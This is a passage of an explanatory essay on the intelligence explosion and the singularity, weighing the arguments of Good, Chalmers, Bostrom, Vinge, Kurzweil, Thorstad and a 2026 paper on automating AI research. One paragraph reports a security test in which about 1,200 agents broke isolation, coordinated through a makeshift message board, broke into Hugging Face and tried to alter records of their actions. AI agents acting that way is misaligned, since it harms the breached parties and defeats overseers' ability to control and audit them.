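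This gives us an endless series of improvements, but they could still add up to very little. Chalmers therefore also assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on, the twenty-fifth machine will be more than ten times as intelligent as the original designer. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would then be more intelligent than the one before, but none would be even 22 per cent more intelligent than the original designer. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if greater intelligence doesn't make a system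 a better designer.

Chalmers does not prove the proportionality thesis, and probably could not without evidence about actual machines, but he identifies what a critic has to deny. He also assumes at first that we can measure intelligence on a single scale. Someone who rejects this can still make the argument about a narrower ability, such as skill at AI research, as long as gains in that ability help produce further gains in it.

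"Absent defeaters" could easily have made the argument empty. If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, then Chalmers would only be saying that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. He avoids this by counting as a defeater only what stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into two kinds:

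- Some are matters of motivation. People or machines might not want to build more intelligent systems, or might decide that a singularity would be bad and prevent the research.
- Others are matters of circumstance. A nuclear war, for instance, could set technology back a long way. A shortage of resources may also belong here, but Chalmers notes that it is sometimes unclear whether a system without resources has the ability at all.

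By this definition, shrinking improvements are not a defeater. If machines try as hard as they can and still make little progress, the argument itself fails, because it was wrong about what they can do.

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series ends within four years. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level in that time. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so the process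 could go a long way before it stopped. The example also assumes that designing a faster computer takes only thinking, but factories and experiments would not speed up just because the designers did.

### Effort and resistance

David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the argument, names Nick Bostrom alongside Chalmers as a philosopher who has defended it at length. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the question of whether machines could improve themselves with a question about rates. He proposed that

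rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort / resistance

Bostrom calls design effort "optimization power" and resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". Design effort includes the work of both people and machines, weighted by its quality. Resistance is the effort a given improvement takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. At the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each improvement adds noticeably to the effort available for the next.

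Suppose that a system past this point has an ability of 100 units and supplies design effort equal to its ability. At the start, 10 units of effort a year raise its ability by one unit, so it improves by 100/10 = 10 units in the first year. What happens next depends on resistance:

| As ability grows, resistance | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 10 | Ability after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 10 | 24 | 259 |
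| rises in proportion to ability | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| rises with the square of ability | 10 | 6 | 175 |

In every row, the system gets better and puts more effort into improving itself. But its progress speeds up only if resistance rises more slowly than effort. If resistance fell, progress would be faster than in any of these cases.

Bostrom believed that once such a process began, it would probably be explosive. He expected the effort put into improving the system to rise sharply, both because the system would contribute more and because its success would attract investment. He also thought that resistance to improvement might be low at the critical time, for example if a machine had every part of intelligence except one last insight.

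His ratio clarifies what people disagree about but can't settle who is right, because resistance is defined as the effort needed for each unit of improvement, which makes the formula true whatever happens. To make a prediction, we need to estimate resistance in advance, and the past may be a poor guide to how hard it will be to improve a system more capable than any we have built.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what returns to expect when a system uses its cognitive work to improve its own cognition, then reinvests the improved cognition in the same way. Similarly, an investor can grow rich by reinvesting returns if they are good enough, but may not if they keep falling. Yudkowsky treated this as an open research question, although he expected the returns to be high enough for an explosion.

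Part of his evidence came from human evolution. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a broadly similar structure, but people have built cities and spacecraft. This suggests that fairly modest improvements to a brain can produce enormous gains in ability. However, natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, so the example is evidence for the benefits of a better brain but little evidence that better brains can keep producing better brains. It may also exaggerate those benefits, because no single human could build a spacecraft, and much of the difference between us and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people have accumulated and passed on.

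Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that AI would progress as steadily as science has. Over the last century, many more people have become scientists, but their brains have stayed much the same. The history of science, which shows the effect of adding researchers, therefore doesn't directly show what would happen if the researchers themselves improved. This is a fair reason to doubt forecasts of steady progress, but it isn't positive evidence that progress would accelerate.

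### Millions of copies

The newest version of the argument, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), starts from a large number of automated AI researchers. It does not depend on a machine that surpasses us at everything or one that rewrites itself. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Some of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the subject well but are not neutral about it. The paper cites both Good and Turing's 1951 talk for the idea of machines that design better successors, but only Good had that idea.

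In this argument, an intelligence explosion is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The argument is mainly about an explosion that comes from software alone, with roughly the same computers. Companies can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they amount to a larger research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it further. A better system can enlarge the workforce by needing less computing power, so that the same computers can run more copies, or by doing better work per copy. Solomonoff described something similar in 1985, which Chalmers called a "population explosion" of AI researchers.

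Chan and colleagues estimate how large the workforce could be at the start:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers.
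4. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the answer is between 2 million and 200 million.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's computing power for running models, most of which the company could use this way only if it stopped serving customers. But even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, and frontier AI companies currently employ only thousands. These assumptions therefore matter less than whether so many researchers could find useful work.

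This version fixes the weakness in Good's comparison. Chan and colleagues need only enough copies of a system about as good as a top human researcher, whereas Good needed one machine that could outdo everyone who designs machines. The systems could also start an explosion by being good at AI research, even if they were poor at other things, such as poetry or politics.

People already use AI to help with this research, and they disagree about what that means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that some observers see the early stages of the loop that Good described. Others compare it to the change from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers more productive without starting an explosion. Chan and colleagues accept that technology has long helped to improve itself, as when better chips run better chip-design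 tools, but they think AI could be different because it may take over more and more of the work. If people still do half of the work, they limit how much the whole process can speed up, but if machines do all of it, every improvement speeds up the entire process.

### The doubts in the 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues are much more cautious than Good. In the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) initially writes that they say self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later adds that they consider it far from certain. In their paper, Chan and colleagues say only that it could happen, describe the evidence as preliminary, and discuss several possible obstacles.

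Diminishing returns are the obstacle with the most data. In many fields, researchers have had to work increasingly hard to keep up the same pace, and adding people helps less when they duplicate one another's work. The returns to research, r, measure how strongly a gain in AI capability raises the rate of further gains. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, AI progress would be ten times faster than today about a year and a half after full automation.

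However, the estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the range of plausible values extends well below 1. They also come from years in which companies were buying far more computing power, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to better hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. Other omissions, such as improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, could make them too low. The estimates suggest that an explosion is possible, but the opposite result is also plausible.

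Computing power could also run short. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't add computers. Suppose a company's computers can run 100 useful experiments a week. A million researchers could run no more of them than a thousand could, so the extra researchers would help only by choosing or designing the experiments better. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest there would be no software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The shortage matters much less if small experiments can show what will work at full size. Nobody outside the companies seems to know which is closer to the truth.

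Data could be another limit. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for this by producing their own attempts and learning from which ones succeed. AI research shares this advantage to some extent, because an AI system can make a change and measure the result. In biology, results may take much longer and cost much more. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce systems that are brilliant at AI research but less impressive elsewhere.

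Chan and colleagues have even less evidence about the remaining obstacles. If machines did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only ten times faster overall. Theoretical work suggests that sufficiently rapid automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but no one has measured which research tasks will be hard to automate. Large training runs can also take three months or more, no matter how fast the researchers work. Developers might shorten these runs or keep improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can achieve.

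They are also less hopeful than Good about control. He wanted the machine to tell us how to control it, but they say that reliably using AI systems to oversee other AI systems is still unsolved. For example, they describe a security test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. If systems like these designed their successors, they could pass on faults that people no longer had the knowledge or opportunity to find.

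According to Chan and colleagues, automation has not yet made AI research productive enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting closer. Outsiders can't easily tell how close, because to estimate r properly they would need to know how much each company spends on human researchers, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report these figures, along with how quickly their AI systems are improving and how much of the research those systems do.

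## The singularity as accelerating change and as a limit on foresight

"Singularity" can mean an intelligence explosion, but Vernor Vinge also used it to mean a limit on foresight, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it to mean accelerating change. Thinking machines play a smaller part in both views than in Good's. Vinge thought the greater-than-human minds could be enhanced people, and Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence sixteen years before his singularity.

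### Vinge's routes to greater minds

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes the column's central claim that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

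Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, gave four ways in which such minds might arise:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- People could become so closely linked to computers that we would reasonably call them superhuman.
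- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge called the enhancement of people through computers and networks "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier route than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played in such an event in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat either a person or a computer alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Chess is only one game, but its history suggests that enhanced people might lead for a while and then fall behind AI.

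Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress, which Vinge believed would by itself bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He accepted Good's argument that superhuman minds would create still greater ones, and expected them to do so in less and less time. He also thought nobody could prevent this, because any country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else succeeded first.

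Vinge believed that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

### The signs he expected

Vinge thought several signs would precede the singularity. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite and eventually causing lasting unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. The final step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it.

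Some of this has begun. AI systems now do skilled work in mathematics and programming, but they had not caused lasting mass unemployment by late 2026. These signs are weak evidence, because ordinary automation could produce most of them without any superhuman mind.

He also wrote that if no singularity was coming, progress in hardware might level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, but mainly because they were overheating. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, which suited neural networks very well.

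Vinge suggested a better test in 1998. He imagined a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in power would add the same amount of effectiveness, and large software projects would keep failing. He would bet on this outcome if engineers continued to design every part of their systems deliberately, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to less predictable, biological methods for the most powerful systems. He thought we might know in ten or fifteen years.

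Fourteen years later, a neural network won the 2012 contest in recognizing photographs, and developers now train their most capable systems instead of writing them line by line. The prediction was good. Developers got around one obstacle, but there may be others between them and superhuman intelligence.

### Whether greater intelligence makes the future unknowable

In a 1995 *Wired* interview collected by Elon University, Vinge said of the singularity that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The best argument for this is that you can't predict exactly what a more intelligent mind will do unless you are at least as intelligent as it is. If you always knew which move a chess champion would make, you could play as well as the champion.

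We can predict the result of a more intelligent machine's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. An amateur playing Deep Blue cannot predict its next move but can be almost certain of losing, because the amateur knows that Deep Blue is designed to win and plays chess well. Physical laws also let us predict some limits on what a machine could do. However intelligent it was, it could not send a signal faster than light.

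We might not know what goal a superhuman mind would have. Nick Bostrom answered in 1998 that its creators would choose its values, so we could partly predict the future by working out what those people wanted. This works only if they succeed in giving the machine the values they intended, which is far from certain.

Things can be unpredictable without being intelligent. The weather is hard to predict, and so was Turing's small program that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another. Vinge therefore needed to show that superhuman minds would make the future much less predictable than it already is, and their greater intelligence alone does not show this.

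Bostrom was taking part in a debate organized by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge then replied. Vinge had compared our understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of us. Hanson objected that a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems incapable of abstract thought, while we can think abstractly about many kinds of mind, including minds more capable than ours.

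Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He also said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to the new wording.

The weaker claim is plausible, and we may already have small examples of it, such as the Yang–Mills proof that physicists accepted without claiming to understand fully. But it doesn't imply that we can foresee nothing beyond a singularity. Which claim is true matters in practice, because if we could know nothing about the world after a singularity, we would have no reason to prefer one way of preparing for it to another.

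Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A mind with "weak superhumanity" is like a person's but runs much faster. We could follow its reasoning if it explained itself and we had enough time. "Strong superhumanity" requires a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. Only a strongly superhuman mind could be permanently beyond our understanding, and we don't know whether we would be as limited as the dog or whether our ability to think abstractly would let us understand it.

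### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to do the work of a human brain. He began with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it fairly well and could compare it with programs for robot vision:

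1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. This makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 calculations for each detection, so it would take about 10^9 calculations a second to match the retina.
3. Moravec assumed that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much as the retina, a compromise between comparing their sizes and comparing their numbers of neurons. The total is 10^13 calculations a second.

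He forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because we don't know that the rest of the brain works as efficiently as the retina. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. But some thought that single neurons might do much more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could have been 10 billion times too slow.

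Such errors matter less if computing power keeps doubling quickly. A ten-billion-fold increase takes about 33 doublings, or about 33 years if power doubles every year but more than 80 if it doubles every two and a half years.

Both of Moravec's hardware forecasts came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built System X, a supercomputer that ran at just over 10^13 calculations a second, for about $5 million. In 2017 a $699 graphics card reached a similar speed. Neither could think like a person, because a fast enough computer still needs the right program. Finding that program by training takes far more computation than Moravec's figure suggests. Meta used about 4 × 10^25 calculations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which would take more than 100,000 years on a computer running at the speed Moravec estimated for the human brain.

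### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

People were extending curves of progress into the future long before Kurzweil. Broderick (2012) describes a graph that the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein published in 1952, showing four ways progress since 1900 might continue. One curve flattened out, another slowed down, and the other two kept rising. Heinlein complained that people relying on common sense tend to choose the flat one.

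Kurzweil made a similar complaint and offered an explanation for the rising curve. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and later work, he argued that technology continues biological evolution and that both speed up over time. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives the argument in three parts:

1. People use the best methods from one stage to create the next. A better computer, for instance, helps engineers design its successor. Capability therefore grows exponentially, by a constant factor in each period.
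2. Success attracts more money and effort, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
3. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but people then find a new one. The overall curve keeps rising although each method follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau.

Computing is his main example. He compared 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 bought. That number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Over this period engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits.

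This record is fairly good evidence that exponential growth can continue through a change of method. It does not establish a law, because engineers may not find another method in time.

Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. We can get this figure by applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. More seriously, nobody has a unit for measuring progress, so there is no agreed way to test Kurzweil's forecast, in *Reinventing humanity*, of twenty years' worth of progress by 2014 and as much again in the following seven years.

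Thinking machines come late in this account. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil said that computers were already working out many details of the next generation's design, and that progress would speed up further when technology took full control of its own development. His theory therefore includes recursive self-improvement, but the acceleration began long before it.

### How he gets 2029 and 2045

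Kurzweil expects that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with such machines. He has long kept to both dates, including in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected machines that could pass the Turing test by 2029. That date depends on both hardware and software. He put the brain's power at 10^16 calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He expected detailed scans to provide working models of the brain by the mid-2020s.

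For the second date he calculated as follows:

1. Ten billion people with brains of 10^16 calculations a second have a combined power of 10^26.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy that much computing power.
3. People will spend about $10^12 a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times as much.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". He thinks machines will by then be redesigning themselves so quickly that people who have not enhanced their own minds will be unable to keep up.

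The threshold of a billion is arbitrary. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would surely be a profound change too, so it is unclear why he places the singularity in the 2040s. At one doubling a year, a threshold of a million would move the date about ten years earlier, and a threshold of a trillion would move it about ten years later.

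The assumed speed of growth matters even more. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 calculations a second for $1,000 takes 33 doublings, or one every nine months for 25 years. Kurzweil still expected similar growth in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), forecasting another billionfold gain in computing per dollar within 25 years. But Epoch AI found that computing per dollar on graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that speed, his calculation puts the singularity after 2100.

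AI has still improved quickly because companies have spent far more on computing and researchers have found better methods. Kurzweil could therefore be right about 2029 even though his hardware forecast was wrong.

Kurzweil does not accept that the singularity will hide the future from us. He thinks we can reason about that future in general terms, and that people will understand more as they merge with machines. This merger is the least supported part of his forecast. Brain implants now let some paralyzed people control a computer, but they don't make anyone more intelligent, and people might never want enhancements that require surgery. If machines improve much faster than implants do, the machines Kurzweil predicts could arrive without the merger that is supposed to keep us involved.

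### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil also plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer and found that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, objected that the way people choose these milestones can create the pattern.

The way events are chosen can make change appear to accelerate. If someone picks one important event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, and so on down to one from ten years ago, each gap will be a tenth as long as the one before, whatever happened in history. Someone using the same method in 1500 would have concluded that progress was accelerating towards 1500.

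To show that he had not simply picked convenient events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, many of which Modis had collected for a study of his own. This makes deliberate selection less likely, but it doesn't remove the bias, because everyone who made a list was looking back from roughly the same time, and recent events seem more important to all of them. The objection does not apply to the data on computing, which measure something definite.

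Modis also thinks that real growth follows an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees about each separate technology but expects a new one to take over every time, keeping overall growth exponential. Nobody can settle this from the curve so far, since an S-curve looks just like an exponential until growth slows. The slower doubling of graphics chips is some evidence for Modis, though only about one kind of hardware.

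### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough to bring about the singularity. It would also take software as capable as a brain, and we could not write that software without understanding how the brain produces thought. They described a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases and need more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow progress in understanding the brain, and they thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

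Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design can't be as complicated as his critics suggested, because it comes from the genome. He estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes, of which about half concerned the brain. In his view, the brain is much more complicated than this only because it repeats the same patterns many times and then learns from experience. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a standard planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better methods for the remaining factor of about 43,000.

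His first point is a good reason to think that a fairly simple learning program could produce complicated abilities. But a short design can still be very hard to find, and the genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it.

Developers have since built language models with many of these abilities without first understanding the brain. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it did not hold back AI the way Allen and Greaves expected. Kurzweil was wrong about the route too, since he expected detailed models of the brain to lead to human-level machines.

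### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of these forecasts were specific enough to check by December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: we have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Probably wrong, though "the means" is vague |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence arrives | 2005–2030 | Right that it would not come before 2005, otherwise open |
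| Moravec: 10^13 calculations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Right, in 2003 |
| Moravec: the same speed in a $1,000 computer | 2030 | Graphics cards reached it in 2017 |
| Kurzweil: glasses and contact lenses write images onto our retinas, and computers "disappear" | 2009 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: Moore's law ends | 2019 | Mostly wrong, as manufacturers were still shrinking transistors |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second | About 2020 | Wrong |
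| Kurzweil: machines match people at everything | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecast for computing power was far too high. A graphics card that went on sale for $699 in 2020 did about 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he had forecast. He had also mentioned a lower estimate for the brain, 10^14 calculations a second, which the card could reach with the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. How well the forecast did therefore depends heavily on which estimate we choose.

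In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, they judged more than half false.

Kurzweil has also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours, so the five-minute and fifteen-minute tests that language models have passed don't settle the bet.

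### "Event horizon" in 2025

Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who said on 23 February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity". Klainerman also quotes Sam Altman, who went further in June, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started".

Nothing that crosses the event horizon of a black hole can return, and people outside can't see in, so the phrase can suggest either a point of no return or a limit on foresight. Altman can hardly have meant a limit on foresight, because in the same essay he predicted systems with novel insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. Klainerman takes the phrase to mean a point of no return, as a claim that AI can now improve itself without people, and he doubts that claim. He accepts that some systems can modify parts of their own software, but says this is far from a general intelligence that keeps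 accelerating by itself.

According to general relativity, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing the horizon. To apply the comparison to AI, we would therefore need evidence that people can no longer stop or redirect its development, and neither statement gives any.

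## The view that capable machines would not bring a singularity

Someone can accept that machines will match people at most intellectual work and still expect no singularity. Critics of this kind disagree with Good about what happens once capable machines exist. David Thorstad thinks growth in machine intelligence would slow down, François Chollet thinks inventions come from civilizations rather than single minds, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the world would take a long time to absorb even very capable machines.

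### Thorstad's demand for evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he questions how fast they would improve afterwards. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that machines will raise their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and our future depends on them.

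The prediction of a singularity is a very strong claim about growth. A quantity that grows exponentially at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date, as it does in this model, is called a finite-time singularity.

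Thorstad points out that growth of this kind can stop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and the total in 2026 was a little over 8 billion.

He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Extraordinary claims, meaning claims that are improbable to begin with, need extraordinary evidence.
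2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Resources and physical laws set limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

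The demand for evidence matters most, because the obstacles show only that growth must slow eventually, which could be too late to make much difference to us. Thorstad also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. His case is therefore stronger against a rise of many orders of magnitude than against the explosion that Chan and colleagues described in 2026, which compresses years of AI progress into months and could end well short of such a rise.

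He goes too far when he says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. He spends most of his paper arguing that defenders of the hypothesis haven't supported it, and a poorly supported claim may still be true.

El Louadi (2025) makes a related argument from history in *Humanity in the Age of AI*: in the sixty years since Good's paper, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement of the kind Good described. But Good predicted an explosion only after someone had built a machine that surpasses people at designing machines. Nobody had built one, so the absence of an explosion is little evidence of what such a machine would do. El Louadi also notes that annual gains on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

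### Chalmers's single observation

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability, by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from one moment. It can't show that the relation will hold through repeated self-improvement, as Chalmers's argument requires. It also comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Skeptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

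He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could avoid this problem by talking only about design ability. The example would then have to show that a slightly better designer produces a machine that is itself a much better designer. But Turing's design ability was arguably far above average, and the machines he designed probably could not design anything.

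These objections remove Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis but do not show that the thesis is false. Researchers can now look for better evidence because some current AI systems, unlike Turing's machines, help design their successors.

### Bostrom's falling resistance

Thorstad also examines each of Bostrom's detailed reasons for thinking that resistance to improvement will stay low. Some describe improvements that may well happen. Engineers who had simulated one human brain could probably make the simulation run faster. They could also train a system on far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress, or give it better hardware. Thorstad replies that none of this would obviously lead to superintelligence, and that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns from improvements to simulated brains. Experience since 2014 supports Thorstad on text, since language models now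 train on probably more text than the library's books contain, and training on text alone has not made them superintelligent.

Bostrom also suggests that a programmer might find a single missing insight, or that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to start improving itself rapidly. Thorstad says both suggestions merely restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis, and he is right that Bostrom needs evidence for them.

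The mathematical part of the dispute is more complicated. Bostrom assumes that a system's design effort equals its intelligence, I, and that resistance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. In suitable units, dividing effort by resistance gives

rate of improvement = I / (1/I) = I²

The system in the earlier example starts with an ability of 100 units and at first gains 10 units a year. With constant resistance, its ability reaches 259 units after ten years. If resistance instead falls as Bostrom assumes, and the system improves continuously, its ability passes every finite level within the same ten years.

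Bostrom bases this assumption on Moore's law. If a constant amount of effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before for the same effort, so the effort needed per unit halves. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, because keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that hardware capacity is not intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

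The rise in research effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than a millionfold, so by the end of that period engineers were adding over a million times as many transistors each year with eighteen times the effort. The effort needed per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 50,000.

Thorstad's conclusion that resistance rose follows only if intelligence grows far more slowly than the number of transistors. For example, if every doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, engineers needed eighteen times the effort for the same gain. The disagreement therefore depends on how we measure intelligence, and neither philosopher has an agreed scale for it.

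If Thorstad is right about growth, one well-known argument for catastrophe is also weaker. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to let a single system dominate the world before anyone could respond. Slower growth would give rivals time to compete and people time to react. Anyone who still predicts a catastrophe would have to explain how machines would cause it without such a large advantage.

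### Chollet on who does the inventing

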